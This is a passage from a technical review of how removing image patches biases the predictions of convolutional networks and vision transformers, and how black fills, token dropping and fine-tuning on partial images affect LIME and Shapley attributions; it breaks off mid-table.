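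The pattern was the same for other pairs of models: ViT-T with ResNet-18, and ViT-S with Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. It also held for ResNet-50 with the other colour and noise fills tested, while blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it.

In another test, the group removed the patches showing people from 21,634 photos in the COCO dataset and checked whether the models still listed the same other objects. For example, a bicycle should stay on the list when its rider is removed. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Some of the change comes from losing real context, since a rider makes a bicycle more likely, but both models lost the same context.

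### How fair are the comparisons?

Jain and colleagues ranked patches for both models by the gradients of a ResNet-50, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in each pixel. When the most salient patches go first, ResNet-50 loses the patches it is most sensitive to, while ViT-S loses patches chosen for another model, which may explain part of ViT-S's lead in this order. When the least salient go first, the ranking favours ResNet-50, which keeps its own most important patches the longest. Its predictions still flipped quickly, so the least-salient-first result is the more convincing of the two. Naseer and colleagues took their order from a transformer and still found the transformers ahead.

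Both papers count random removal in patches, so 50 percent means half of them. The two groups count differently when they remove patches by salience. Naseer and colleagues remove a percentage of the "foreground information", measured by DINO's attention. They note that half of this information may lie in only 10 percent of the pixels, so removing the most salient 50 percent could take away about 20 patches, while removing the least salient 50 percent could take away about 176.

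Comparing their random and salient curves at the same percentage is therefore a mistake. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method. ResNet-50 keeps 44.8 percent accuracy when half the salient content is removed, but only 2.4 percent when half the patches are removed at random. Salient removal probably blacked out far fewer patches, so this gap doesn't show that the foreground matters less than random patches. One can still compare different models within a single setting.

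Training augmentation is a more serious confound. DeiT is trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photo into another, and random erasing, which overwrites a rectangle. Some of its robustness may therefore come from being trained on photos with regions missing. *TdAttenMix* (2025), which presents a later method for mixing training photos, supports this. It reports that a DeiT-S trained with its method is more accurate than the standard DeiT-S at every level of removal in the three settings of Naseer and colleagues, although the two models differ only in augmentation.

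Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by training both models with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. Their main comparison has a different weakness, because they dropped the removed patches' tokens from ViT-S but gave ResNet-50 black squares. They also ran ViT-S with black patches, and it still showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Augmentation and fill were the same for both models in that comparison, so architecture does seem to contribute to the difference between these two models.

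The same may not be true of convolutional networks in general. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, adopted many design and training choices from transformers, including their heavy augmentation. Malik and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, ViT, Swin and two state-space models on 5,000 ImageNet images. Swin is a transformer that starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels. State-space models process the patches as a sequence and carry a running summary from one to the next. VMamba is a pure state-space model, while MambaVision also uses attention.

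The images were easy, and every model scored at least 92 percent on them with nothing missing. The table gives the accuracy of the large ("B") version of each newer model when random squares of four sizes cover half the image. These values come from the sixth row of the published tables, which have ten rows for nine levels of removal. The first row is presumably the score with nothing removed, because it is nearly the same for every square size.

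| Model | 16-pixel squares | 8-pixel squares | 4-pixel squares | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | 58.1 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| ViT-B | 89.2 | 40.0 | 15.2 | 43.3 |
| Swin-B | 93.3 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 31.1 |
| VMamba-B | 90.9 | 58.3 | 11.6 | 42.1 |
| MambaVision-B | 78.9 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 27.9 |

With 16-pixel squares, ConvNeXt-B comes within half a point of ViT-B, even though ViT-B was pre-trained on a larger dataset. Convolution therefore doesn't inevitably cause the collapse seen in ResNet-50. The gap is wider between the small ("S") versions, where ViT scores 85.1 percent and ConvNeXt 74.4 percent. The table also can't show whether ConvNeXt's robustness comes from its design or its augmentation, since both changed together.

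### The size and shape of the holes

The other columns of the table show how much the transformer's advantage depends on where the black squares fall. Going from 16-pixel to 8-pixel squares halves ViT-B's accuracy, although the same share of the image is missing, probably because an 8-pixel square covers only a quarter of a ViT patch. When half of these smaller squares are black, a given patch has about a 1 in 16 chance of containing no black squares, so only about 12 of the 196 tokens are intact, compared with 98 for 16-pixel squares. With 8-pixel squares, ViT-B, much like ResNet-50, has black edges in nearly everything it processes, and it falls 18 points behind ConvNeXt-B.

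Swin-B fits this explanation. Its accuracy hardly drops with 8-pixel squares, which each cover exactly four of its small patches, but falls to 31.1 percent with single black pixels, which damage nearly all of its patches. The explanation is incomplete, because Swin-B also loses 19 points between 8-pixel and 4-pixel squares, even though both sizes cover whole patches.

Malik and colleagues also removed pixels by position, blacking out a growing share of the pixels in each patch from one side of the image to the other. The pure ViT models did poorly, while VMamba and ConvNeXt did well. This method damages most patches partly and few completely, so it again leaves the ViT few clean tokens.

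This qualifies the control by Naseer and colleagues, who shifted the black squares off the grid and still found transformers well ahead. Their baseline was ResNet-50, whose accuracy was already near zero, so a transformer could lose much of its accuracy and still score far higher. In a related test with squares of different sizes, the transformers did best when the squares covered whole patches, as 32-pixel squares do. With 56-pixel squares, the gap to ResNet-50 narrowed considerably, probably because a few large squares can hide every useful part of an object, and then no classifier can recognise it.

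Jain and colleagues found bias in ResNet-50 at every size of square they tried, but less at the largest size, 56 pixels. Artificial edges may also explain the smaller bias at 56 pixels. When random 56-pixel squares cover half an image, they create about 700 pixels of edge, a quarter of what 16-pixel squares create.

The group then removed 50 superpixels from images that had more than 130. Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the black regions don't form a grid. ResNet-50 still showed strong bias, and dropping tokens in the transformer still reduced bias substantially. A resemblance to crosswords may explain which classes ResNet-50 predicts when the holes are square, but the bias also occurs without a regular pattern.

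### Newer models

Recent studies rarely test all three removal orders, and most were designed to compare training methods or robustness rather than to study explanations. They do show how widely the earlier contrast between ResNet-50 and transformers holds.

CLIP is a model trained to match photos with captions, and it classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered photos of 18 kinds of vehicle with grey in five patterns. Their robustness score is average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, divided by accuracy on uncovered photos. A convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP had the same accuracy on uncovered photos, 34.8 percent, which makes them easy to compare.

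| Grey pattern | Convolutional CLIP (RN50x4) | Transformer CLIP (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Small dots ("snow") | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| Thin streaks ("rain") | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Random cells of a 10 by 10 grid | 48.9 | 64.5 |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| One block growing from the left | 72.2 | 74.8 |

The transformer's lead over the convolutional model is large when the grey is scattered and small when it forms one block. A single block adds one edge, so most of the decline probably comes from lost information, which affects both models similarly. Scattered grey adds edges throughout the image, and the convolutional model does much worse on it. The grid cells are about 22 pixels wide and don't match the transformer's patches, so alignment can't explain its lead. There are only about 30 test photos per class and each test was run only once, so differences of two or three points are weak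 evidence. The gaps of 15 to 22 points are less likely to be due to chance.

Scores of this kind can fall even when accuracy on covered photos does not, because they divide by the accuracy on complete photos. When van Woerden and colleagues trained a new classification layer on top of one CLIP model, its accuracy on complete photos rose from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, while its robustness to "snow" fell from 54.0 to 36.0. Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives the average accuracy under snow, which was about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it.

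Training can also make a large difference between models with the same architecture. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained several large vision transformers on ImageNet without labels, added a classification layer, and replaced patches with the mean colour. Two of the models were masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches. One had its full depth throughout training, and the other started with four layers and gained more. The finished networks had the same architecture, and their accuracy on full images differed by only 0.84 percentage points. With half the patches replaced at random, the model that gained layers kept about 75 percent of its accuracy and the other about 52 percent.

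The same study removed either the whole object or the whole background, using exact outlines. The two salience orders approximate these end points.

| Model | Full image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, fixed depth | 78.8 | 57.8 | 15.4 |
| Masked autoencoder, grown | 79.7 | 63.7 | 17.9 |
| DINOv3, fixed depth | 85.3 | 79.4 | 33.2 |

DINOv3, a successor of DINO, loses only 6 points when the entire background turns grey, while the fixed-depth autoencoder loses 21 points on the same images with the same pixels missing. Since the object alone is usually enough for DINOv3, much of the autoencoder's loss probably comes from using the remaining pixels poorly, as with ResNet-50 under least-salient-first removal. A masked autoencoder's main network trains only on visible patches, with the hidden ones left out of the sequence, so a grey patch is unfamiliar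 to it. DINOv3 also classifies a third of the images correctly when the object is missing, so either the surroundings or the outline of the hole must carry some information about the class.

In *CODI*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked patches by the model's own attention, which avoids borrowing salience from another network. They found that the class token in DINOv2-style models attends mainly to a few distinctive patches, such as an animal's eyes and mouth. They then removed either the patches with the most attention or random ones. Their new training method changes only the prediction targets for hidden patches, by mixing in a little information about the whole image, and it raised accuracy under both kinds of removal. How steeply accuracy falls when the most salient patches go first therefore depends partly on how many patches the model has learned to use, as well as on where the evidence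 is in the photo.

CLIP-type models also handle missing patches better when they are trained on masked images. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with a version trained on partly masked images. When more than 20 percent of the image is missing, the masked version is more accurate, though only by about 0.7 percent. A third model, which was also trained to reconstruct images, is over six times as accurate as ordinary CLIP when more than 80 percent is missing.

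Training methods rank similarly when real objects block the view. *PoseBench* (2026) measures how well image features can match objects in the same pose when something in the scene partly hides them. Under heavy occlusion, DINOv2 features degraded least, and features from ViTs trained on labels were among those that degraded most. DeiT III hardly degraded, but only because its scores were already low. This is weak support because matching poses is a different task from classification, but the test used no artificial fill.

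Every study that tests ResNet-50 confirms the original finding that its predictions collapse under scattered black patches. Researchers still cite this as a contrast between convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues, for example, show photos that ResNet-50 gets wrong with black patches and vision transformers get right with dropped tokens, and they attribute the difference to architecture. Later results don't support such a broad conclusion. A modern convolutional network can match a transformer, and two transformers of identical design can differ by more than 20 points in how much accuracy they keep.

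Transformers can also make the kind of error that ResNet-50 makes when the least salient patches are removed first. Sridhar and colleagues found it in their ViT for brain scans, which uses black patches as stand-ins for missing input. As they removed more patches, the predictions shifted towards "healthy", even when they spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

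## Does dropping tokens remove the distortion?

Token dropping leaves the removed patches out of the computation instead of replacing them with black squares. Attention masking in every layer gives the same output. In most published comparisons, either method distorts a vision transformer's predictions less than black patches do. But substantial distortion remains when much of the image is missing, unless the model has trained on partial images.

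### Results in favour of dropping

Jain and colleagues ran ViT-S on ImageNet photos with patches blacked out and again with those patches' tokens dropped, and compared both runs with ResNet-50 on blacked-out patches. Black patches distorted ViT-S's predictions much less than ResNet-50's, as measured by class entropy, flip rate and WordNet similarity. Dropping the tokens reduced the distortion further. Both ViT-S runs used the same trained weights, so the difference between them must come from how the missing patches were handled.

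The group does not quantify this gain. It describes the skew in the class distribution as "eliminated" in one place, but says elsewhere only that dropping tokens substantially reduces the bias. The weaker claim is safer, because class entropy can stay high even when predictions are wrong, if the errors are spread over many classes.

Jain and colleagues' other argument comes from retraining. If a model handles missing patches badly because it saw none in training, a copy trained on partial images should do better. They trained new copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S with a random half of the patches removed, using black patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S, and left the other training settings unchanged. They tested each copy with the same stand-in used in its training. Retraining helped ResNet-50, but ViT-S's predictions changed about as often as before. They concluded that a transformer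 with dropped tokens needs no retraining. Avoiding retraining would be useful because an explanation of a retrained copy may not hold for the original model.

The retraining result is good evidence that unfamiliar input causes few extra flips in ViT-S. It is weaker evidence about other distortions, because flip rate doesn't count changes that leave the top class in place. In the dog photo, the breed has a probability of 0.90 with the full image and a best-effort probability of 0.86 with the owner hidden. If the model returned 0.60 because so many tokens were missing, the prediction would not flip, but an explanation would attribute 0.30 to the owner instead of 0.04.

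The retrained copy is also an imperfect standard at high removal rates. It was trained on images with about 98 visible patches, so an image with only 20 was unlike its training data too. If both copies of ViT-S handled such images badly, their flip rates could match even though both copies' predictions were far from the best-effort prediction.

Jain and colleagues repeated the flip-rate test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos in ten classes. ViT-S with dropped tokens again kept its predictions longer than ResNet-50, so the result doesn't depend on having 1,000 classes. The low resolution of the photos may have contributed, though. The researchers enlarged them from 32 to 224 pixels a side, so a 16-pixel patch covers only about 2.3 by 2.3 of the original pixels. Neighbouring patches look much alike, so removing a random half of them probably hides less than it would in a sharp photo.

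### Results against

Covert and colleagues chose attention masking partly because of Jain and colleagues' work, but they tested it against a stricter standard, which was how close the class probabilities were to the best-effort prediction. To test this, they measured the KL divergence from the full-image prediction as they removed random patches.

They used ViT-Base classifiers for three datasets. ImageNette consists of ten ImageNet classes, MURA of X-rays of bones and joints labelled normal or abnormal, and Oxford-IIIT Pets of photos in 37 classes. On each they compared seven treatments. Five left the classifier as it was:

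- attention masking before the softmax
- attention masking after the softmax
- pixels set to zero
- tokens set to zero
- patches borrowed from other images

The other two used copies of the classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned on partial images, one with attention masking and one with zeroed pixels.

With less than 25 percent of the patches missing, most treatments stayed close to the full-image predictions. They did especially well on ImageNette, which Covert and colleagues attribute to its large objects. With more patches missing, all five treatments without fine-tuning, including attention masking, moved away from the full-image predictions. The two fine-tuned copies stayed closest throughout, and the results for top-class accuracy were similar.

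A rise in divergence alone would be weak evidence of distortion, because divergence also includes the effect of lost information. That effect is the same for every treatment, so subtracting one treatment's score from another's removes it. Suppose plain masking scores 0.50 at some removal rate and fine-tuned masking scores 0.20. The fine-tuned copy's distance from the best-effort prediction can't be negative, so plain masking's distance must be at least 0.30. The gap between the curves is therefore a lower bound on the distortion that remains with plain masking.

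Once the model had trained on partial images, zeroed pixels worked about as well as masking. A zeroed patch still takes part in attention and contributes a value, so if this added content were the main problem, masking should still have worked better. The result suggests that the distortion comes mainly from the model not having learned what a missing patch looks like. Without that training, dropping tokens removes the false content but still gives the model an input it hasn't learned to handle.

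### Why a shorter sequence can distort the output

Neither paper traces the remaining distortion through the layers, but it could arise because attention is divided among fewer tokens. With 15/16 of the patches gone, about 12 patch tokens and the class token remain. If a token spread its attention evenly, the class token would receive 0.5 percent of it in the full sequence of 197 tokens and 7.7 percent in a sequence of 13. Each layer would then mix in about fifteen times as much of the class token's own content as it did in training.

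The weighted sums also become less stable. An average of 13 independent values varies about four times as much as an average of 197, because the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. Later layers were trained on sums over 197 tokens, so they may receive values outside the usual range even though every visible patch is genuine. These estimates are rough because attention is uneven and neighbouring patches are not independent. But they explain why a few missing patches cause little trouble and why fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to sums over fewer tokens, helps.

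### Masked and black patches in medical images

The least favourable results for masking come from Sridhar and colleagues, even though Eric Wong is an author of both their paper and the one by Jain and colleagues. They tested ViT-B/16, a Base-size model with 16-pixel patches, on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and breast tissue images from BreakHis. They removed random patches at sixteen rates, from none to 15/16, and measured class skew as

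Σ p ln(p/q),

where q is the share of full images that the model assigns to a class, p is the share of partial images it assigns to that class, and the sum runs over all classes. If a model assigns full images to two classes 50/50 and partial images 80/20, the skew is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

The table shows averages over the removal rates, as Sridhar and colleagues report them, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The last column is for models they fine-tuned while removing each patch with probability one half. A skew of zero means the class shares haven't changed.

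| Dataset | Black patches | Attention masking | Mean colour | Fine-tuned on partial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.0007 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.027 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.420 | 0.022 |

Compared with black patches, attention masking reduced the skew by 12 percent on CheXpert and 18 percent on BreakHis, but raised it by 19 percent on the brain scans. Switching the fill from black to the mean colour changed the skew more than masking did on all three datasets, but did not always reduce it.

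The differences between black patches and masking are small in practice. With two balanced classes, a skew of 0.118 corresponds to a split of about 74/26 and a skew of 0.140 to about 76/24. The brain scans have four classes (three types of tumour and "no tumour"). If these were equally common and only one class gained, its share would rise from 25 percent to 48 percent with black patches and to 50 percent with masking.

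The table gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether these differences would hold up on another test set. As a rough guide, a share of 80 percent measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Against a 50/50 baseline, an error of that size would change the skew by about 0.018, nearly as much as the 0.022 difference between the two brain-scan results. Using the same images for both stand-ins should cancel some of this error. Masking and black patches seem to have done about equally badly on the brain scans, and masking may have a modest advantage on the other two datasets.

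The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning on partial images removed over 99 percent of the black-patch skew on the brain scans, 84 percent on CheXpert and 88 percent on BreakHis. Covert and colleagues, using other datasets and another measure, also found that training on partial images helps far more than masking alone.

The same study tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Replacing words with a placeholder gave a skew of 0.161 on MedQA and 0.189 on MedMCQA. Attention masking lowered these to 0.027 and 0.140. Cutting the words out, which shortened the text, gave 0.150 and 0.259. Cutting probably gave more skew than masking because it changes the positions of the remaining words. Token dropping in a vision transformer avoids this, since each token keeps its original position vector.

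### What each measure can detect

Jain and colleagues mainly used flip rate, class entropy and WordNet similarity, Covert and colleagues KL divergence, and Sridhar and colleagues class skew. These measures respond to different faults, so a stand-in can do well on one and badly on another.

The table shows four invented cases with two classes each. In every case, the full-image prediction gives the top class a probability of 0.95. In the first three, the classes are split 50/50 and enough evidence stays visible that the best-effort prediction equals the full-image prediction, so any change is bias. In the fourth, the split is 60/40, no evidence is left, and the model returns the exact best-effort prediction, so there is no bias.

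| What happens after removal | Flip rate | Class skew | KL from full-image prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability falls to 0.60 on every image | 0% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 20 percent of each class switches to the other | 20% | 0 | 0.53 |
| 60 percent of one class switches to the other | 30% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| No evidence is left and the model is ideal | 40% | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Only KL divergence detects the loss of confidence in the first case. This matters for explanations because most removal-based methods compute attributions from scores or probabilities rather than the top class. In the second case, a fifth of the predictions are wrong, but class skew is zero because the errors in the two directions cancel out.

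The ideal model has the highest flip rate and class skew in the table, and its KL divergence is higher than that of the badly biased model in the first row. Therefore, none of the three numbers is an absolute measure of bias.

WordNet similarity also has a limitation. It is good at detecting the mazes and crosswords that ResNet-50 predicted, but poor at detecting errors among similar classes, because it treats a change to a related class as mild. If missing tokens made a model call every terrier a "beagle", the measure would record short distances.

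### How much skew would an ideal model show?

The last row of the table bears directly on the medical results. If 60 percent of the scans are healthy and no evidence is left, an ideal model labels every scan "healthy", and the skew is

1 × ln(1/0.6) = 0.511 nats.

That is more than twice the highest value for black patches or masking in the study by Sridhar and colleagues. This calculation and the others in this passage are based on the definition of class skew and are not published results.

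Evidence normally disappears gradually, but suppose that removing patches destroys all the evidence in some scans, regardless of class, and none in the others. The ideal model then predicts "healthy" for every scan without evidence and classifies the rest correctly.

| Scans with no evidence left | Scans labelled healthy | Class skew without any bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| 30 percent | 72% | 0.031 |
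| 50 percent | 80% | 0.092 |
| 80 percent | 92% | 0.264 |
| All | 100% | 0.511 |

The unbiased part of the skew thus grows faster as fewer patches remain. In an average over removal rates up to 15/16, the highest rates have a lot of influence.

On medical images, even an unbiased model's predictions can be skewed when the classes are balanced. For example, if a dataset has 50 scans with a tumour and 50 without, and removal completely hides the tumour in 10 scans, then 60 scans show no tumour, of which 50 are healthy. The ideal model gives each of the 60 an 83 percent probability of being healthy and labels them all "healthy". Its predictions therefore split 60/40 instead of 50/50, a skew of 0.020 nats. The model predicts "healthy" more often because that class is defined by the absence of a finding. ImageNet has no such class, so hiding the dog in a photo doesn't create evidence for "no dog".

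So part of the skew in the medical results may not be bias. The fine-tuned models give an idea of how large that part is, because they learned to predict from partial images. As a share of the skew under attention masking, their skew was below 1 percent on the brain scans, 18 percent on CheXpert and 14 percent on BreakHis. If these models were close to ideal, most of the skew under attention masking was avoidable bias.

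The models may not have been close to ideal. Dropping each patch with probability one half removes between 77 and 119 of the 196 patches from nearly every training image. The models would hardly ever have trained on images with 184 patches missing, so some of their remaining skew may itself be bias. A low skew is convincing only alongside good accuracy on the same partial images, because a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would also have no skew.

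Averaging the class probabilities over the dataset, instead of counting top classes, would remove the problem. With random removal, lost information can't change that average, so the ideal model scores zero at every removal rate. Any change beyond sampling error would be bias, although the measure would still miss errors that cancel out.

Jain and colleagues' class entropy has the same weakness as class skew because it is also based on the model's top predicted classes. With every patch hidden, an ideal model would predict the same class for every image, and the entropy would fall from 10 bits to zero. If anything, this makes the ViT-S results more favourable to dropping tokens, because entropy stayed high even though the lost information could have lowered it.

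### Why the results can all be right

Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens does better than blacking out patches. Covert and colleagues found that masking does clearly worse than using a model that has learned to handle partial images. Both findings can be true of the same model because they compare against different alternatives. The medical results are consistent with both, since masking had less skew than black patches on two of three datasets and far more than the fine-tuned models on all three.

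The retraining results are harder to reconcile. Jain and colleagues found that training on partial images made little difference to ViT-S, while Covert and colleagues found a clear benefit for ViT-Base. The choice of measure explains part of this difference, because a model can lose confidence without changing its top class. But Covert and colleagues saw a similar pattern in top-class accuracy, so the measure can't explain all of it. The type of image can't explain the difference either, because ImageNette consists of ImageNet photos.

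Differences in training may account for the rest. Jain and colleagues trained ViT-S on the whole of ImageNet, whereas Covert and colleagues used larger models and classifiers for much narrower tasks. During retraining, ViT-S always had half its patches missing, while Covert and colleagues drew the number of visible patches evenly between none and all. Their fine-tuned copies were therefore trained on some nearly empty images, where the original classifiers did worst. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each one matters.

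The meaning of a skew value depends on the number of classes. Suppose removal sends a random 10 percent of images to one particular class and leaves the other predictions alone. With 1,000 equally common classes, that class's share of predictions rises from 0.1 to about 10 percent, and the skew is 0.371 nats. With two equally common classes, the split moves from 50/50 to 55/45, and the skew is 0.005 nats, more than 70 times smaller.

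For ImageNet, this means that the class distribution would clearly show if "maze" or "crossword puzzle" became a common prediction. The high entropy of ViT-S is therefore strong evidence that dropping tokens doesn't push many photos towards one class, but much weaker evidence that the individual predictions are right, because errors can spread over hundreds of classes. With few classes, a moderate skew requires a large disturbance. To reach 0.140 with four balanced classes, removal would have to send a random third of all images to a single class.

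The studies also used different removal rates. Covert and colleagues found little drift with under a quarter of the patches missing. Sridhar and colleagues averaged their results over sixteen rates, but only four are that low, and one of those is zero. Their results mostly reflect rates at which plain masking had already drifted on the other datasets, so they can't show how masking compares with black patches when only a few patches are missing.

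The images may explain why masking did worst on the brain scans. These scans have a black background, and Sridhar and colleagues removed patches whether or not they were already black. Blacking out an already black patch changes nothing, but masking it changes the attention weights of all the remaining tokens. Even over the brain, a black patch differs less from what the model was trained on, because every training scan contained black areas. Stained cells normally fill the frame in the BreakHis tissue images, where black patches caused the most skew and masking brought the largest improvement. This explanation fits all three datasets, but three are too few to confirm it.

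Sridhar and colleagues point out that medical images vary less than ImageNet photos, and that nobody knows how the bias depends on the variability of the data and the design of the model. Until someone tests the same model with the same measure on both kinds of image, the medical results are a reason to test token dropping on each new dataset rather than assume it works.

### Removing one token at a time

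Explanation methods that remove more tokens are also more exposed to distortion. Kang and colleagues drop one token at a time, far fewer than the number at which Covert and colleagues saw the output drift under masking.

A small distortion can still matter when the effect being measured is also small. Kang and colleagues measure a token's influence by how much dropping it lowers the probability of the correct class. They divide the average influence of tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average influence of those inside. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

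Suppose removing a token truly lowers the probability by an average of 0.001 outside the object and 0.004 inside it, a ratio of 0.25. If the shorter sequence lowered the probability by a further 0.001 whichever token was missing, the averages would become 0.002 and 0.005, and the ratio would rise to 0.40. The background would seem more important than it is, but an equal shift can't push the ratio above 1. A model that relies on the object would appear to rely on the background only if the distortion were larger for background tokens than for object tokens.

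## How does the distortion get into LIME and Shapley explanations?

LIME and most Shapley methods compute attributions from the model's outputs on partial images, so errors the stand-in causes in those outputs carry over into the attributions. These errors rarely affect all patches equally, so they can change which patches rank highest.

### How LIME turns scores into attributions

Jain and colleagues ran LIME in these steps:

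1. Draw a random pattern z of 196 ones and zeros, where zᵢ = 1 keeps patch i and zᵢ = 0 removes it.
2. Remove the patches marked 0 with the chosen stand-in, run the model, and record the score y of the class it predicted for the full image. The group used the logit, the raw score that a softmax later turns into a probability.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 patterns.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the pattern.
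5. Use the fitted weight wᵢ as the attribution of patch i.

The fit in step 4 is a ridge regression. It finds the constant b and the weights that minimise

Σ (y − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σ wᵢ²,

where the first sum runs over the patterns. The last term favours small weights, which steadies the fit when there are few patterns per patch.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains models that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It uses 1,200 masking patterns, masks superpixels instead of patches, and keeps each region visible with a probability of 0.7. A positive weight means that the predicted authenticity falls when the masking colour covers the region, so every weight is relative to that colour.

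The stand-in enters only in step 2, because the regression works with patterns and scores and has no access to pixels. Each score is the sum of an ideal score, which the best-effort prediction would give, and an error from the stand-in. For a fixed set of patterns, the ridge weights are a linear function of the scores, so they split in the same way:

w = w(ideal) + w(error).

Running LIME on the errors alone would show exactly how far off each attribution is. If every missing patch lowers the score by the same amount, all the weights rise by about that amount and their ranking stays the same.

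With a fill, though, the error usually depends on what the patch contained. Replacing pixels p with a fill b changes the patch's token by (b − p)E, which is close to zero if the patch already has the fill's colour. If the dog's owner wears a black sleeve, blacking it out changes almost nothing, so LIME gives the sleeve a weight near zero. A white fill could give the same sleeve a large weight.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested LIME on a photo of a band-aid, using eight solid fills that included black and several mean and median colours. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of these fills, but a version that filled the gaps with generated content did. According to the paper, LIME performs poorly when the fill resembles the region it replaces, or when the region's outline reveals what was there. The paper uses a photo chosen as a case where ordinary LIME fails,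 so the example can't show how common such failures are.

An error can also depend on the combination of missing patches, for example when a pattern of holes resembles a crossword. LIME has only one weight per patch, so it can't represent such an error, and the part it can't fit acts much like random noise. Suppose that part has a standard deviation of 2 logits and each pattern removes about half the patches. With 1,000 patterns and 196 patches, each weight then has a standard error of about 0.14 before the ridge term shrinks it. If the logit falls by 10 between the full image and the empty one, the average weight is only about 0.05, so the ranking would be mostly noise apart from a few very influential patches.

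### Eight colours, 28 pairs of explanations

Jain and colleagues measured how much the fill matters by running LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the k highest-scoring patches by Jaccard similarity and averaged the results over 10,000 images. Jaccard similarity is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches share about two, a similarity of about 0.05.

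ResNet-50's lists of top patches for different fill colours agreed only slightly more than random lists would. A black fill and a white fill would therefore give nearly unrelated explanations of the same prediction, at most one of which could be right.

For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the agreement is perfect by construction, because there is no fill colour to change. This doesn't show that the explanations are correct, since a method that always picked the 20 patches in the top left corner would also agree with itself perfectly. The agreement also depends on reusing the same random patterns, since new patterns would change the weights somewhat even with dropped tokens. A fair comparison of the two architectures needs coloured fills on both. Jain and colleagues include ViT-S with coloured fills in their plot but draw no conclusion from it.

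### Removing the patches that LIME ranks highest

The group next checked whether LIME finds patches that matter to the model. In a variant of the deletion test, they removed the k patches with the highest scores and counted how many images kept their original prediction. They tested four rankings on each model: the model's own LIME explanation, one from a model of the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking.

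Blacking out patches in ResNet-50's input flipped its predictions at about the same rate under all four rankings. Dropping tokens from ViT-S flipped predictions fastest when the ranking came from the model's own explanation, and second fastest when it came from the other seed's explanation. Few predictions flipped when the tokens were dropped in the order given by ResNet-50's explanation or the random ranking.

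The ResNet-50 result may have arisen because the model's LIME explanations were poor, or because the test was too insensitive to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, since black patches flip this model's predictions almost wherever they are. Both are probably true. The disagreement across colours suggests that the explanations were poor, while the model's predictions flip quickly even when the least salient patches are removed first, as they would if the test were insensitive. When the group repeated the experiment with models trained on images with half the patches missing, ResNet-50's own explanation performed best, while the results for ViT-S barely changed. Retraining could have improved both the explanations and the test, so it doesn't separate the two reasons.

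The failure also occurs with another explanation method and with superpixels instead of square patches. Masks learned by gradient descent, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, did no better than random on ResNet-50. With superpixels, the four rankings were again harder to tell apart on ResNet-50 than on ViT-S. Removing random superpixels changed ViT-S's predictions more than removing random patches, probably because superpixels are larger on average.

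Kang and colleagues say that missingness bias affects LIME, and argue that transformers avoid the bias by discarding tokens. The LIME experiments support the narrower claim that LIME's ranking for ViT-S predicts which tokens will change that model's output when dropped. Because LIME and the test both dropped tokens, the test would not detect an error common to both.

### Shapley values and a penalty for missing patches

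A Shapley value is a patch's average effect over all removal orders. Let v(S) be the class score when only the patches in the set S are visible, and let N be the number of patches. The Shapley value of patch i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the score when patch i joins the visible set S. The first is the share of all N! orders in which exactly the patches in S come before i. Adding patches in every possible order gives the same average as removing them in every possible order.

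In the three-patch example, either A or B is enough for the full score of 4. The formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty set, 1/6 to each single patch and 1/3 to the pair. Patch A raises the score only when it joins the empty set or C, so its value is 4 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6 = 2, which matches the average over the six orders. B again gets 2 and C gets 0.

Now suppose that the stand-in lowers the score by 1 point for every missing patch. Adding a patch to the visible set also removes its 1-point penalty, so all three values rise by 1, to 3, 3 and 1. The ranking is unchanged, but C now seems to contribute even though it is irrelevant to the class.

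A penalty that depends on which patches are missing together can change the ranking. Suppose the score drops by 6 points whenever A and C are both missing, because those two holes together resemble another class. In half of all orders, C is added before A and gets credit for removing the penalty, so its value rises by 3. A gains 3 in the same way, and B gains nothing.

| Penalty from the stand-in | A | B | C | Sum |
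|---|---|---|---|---|
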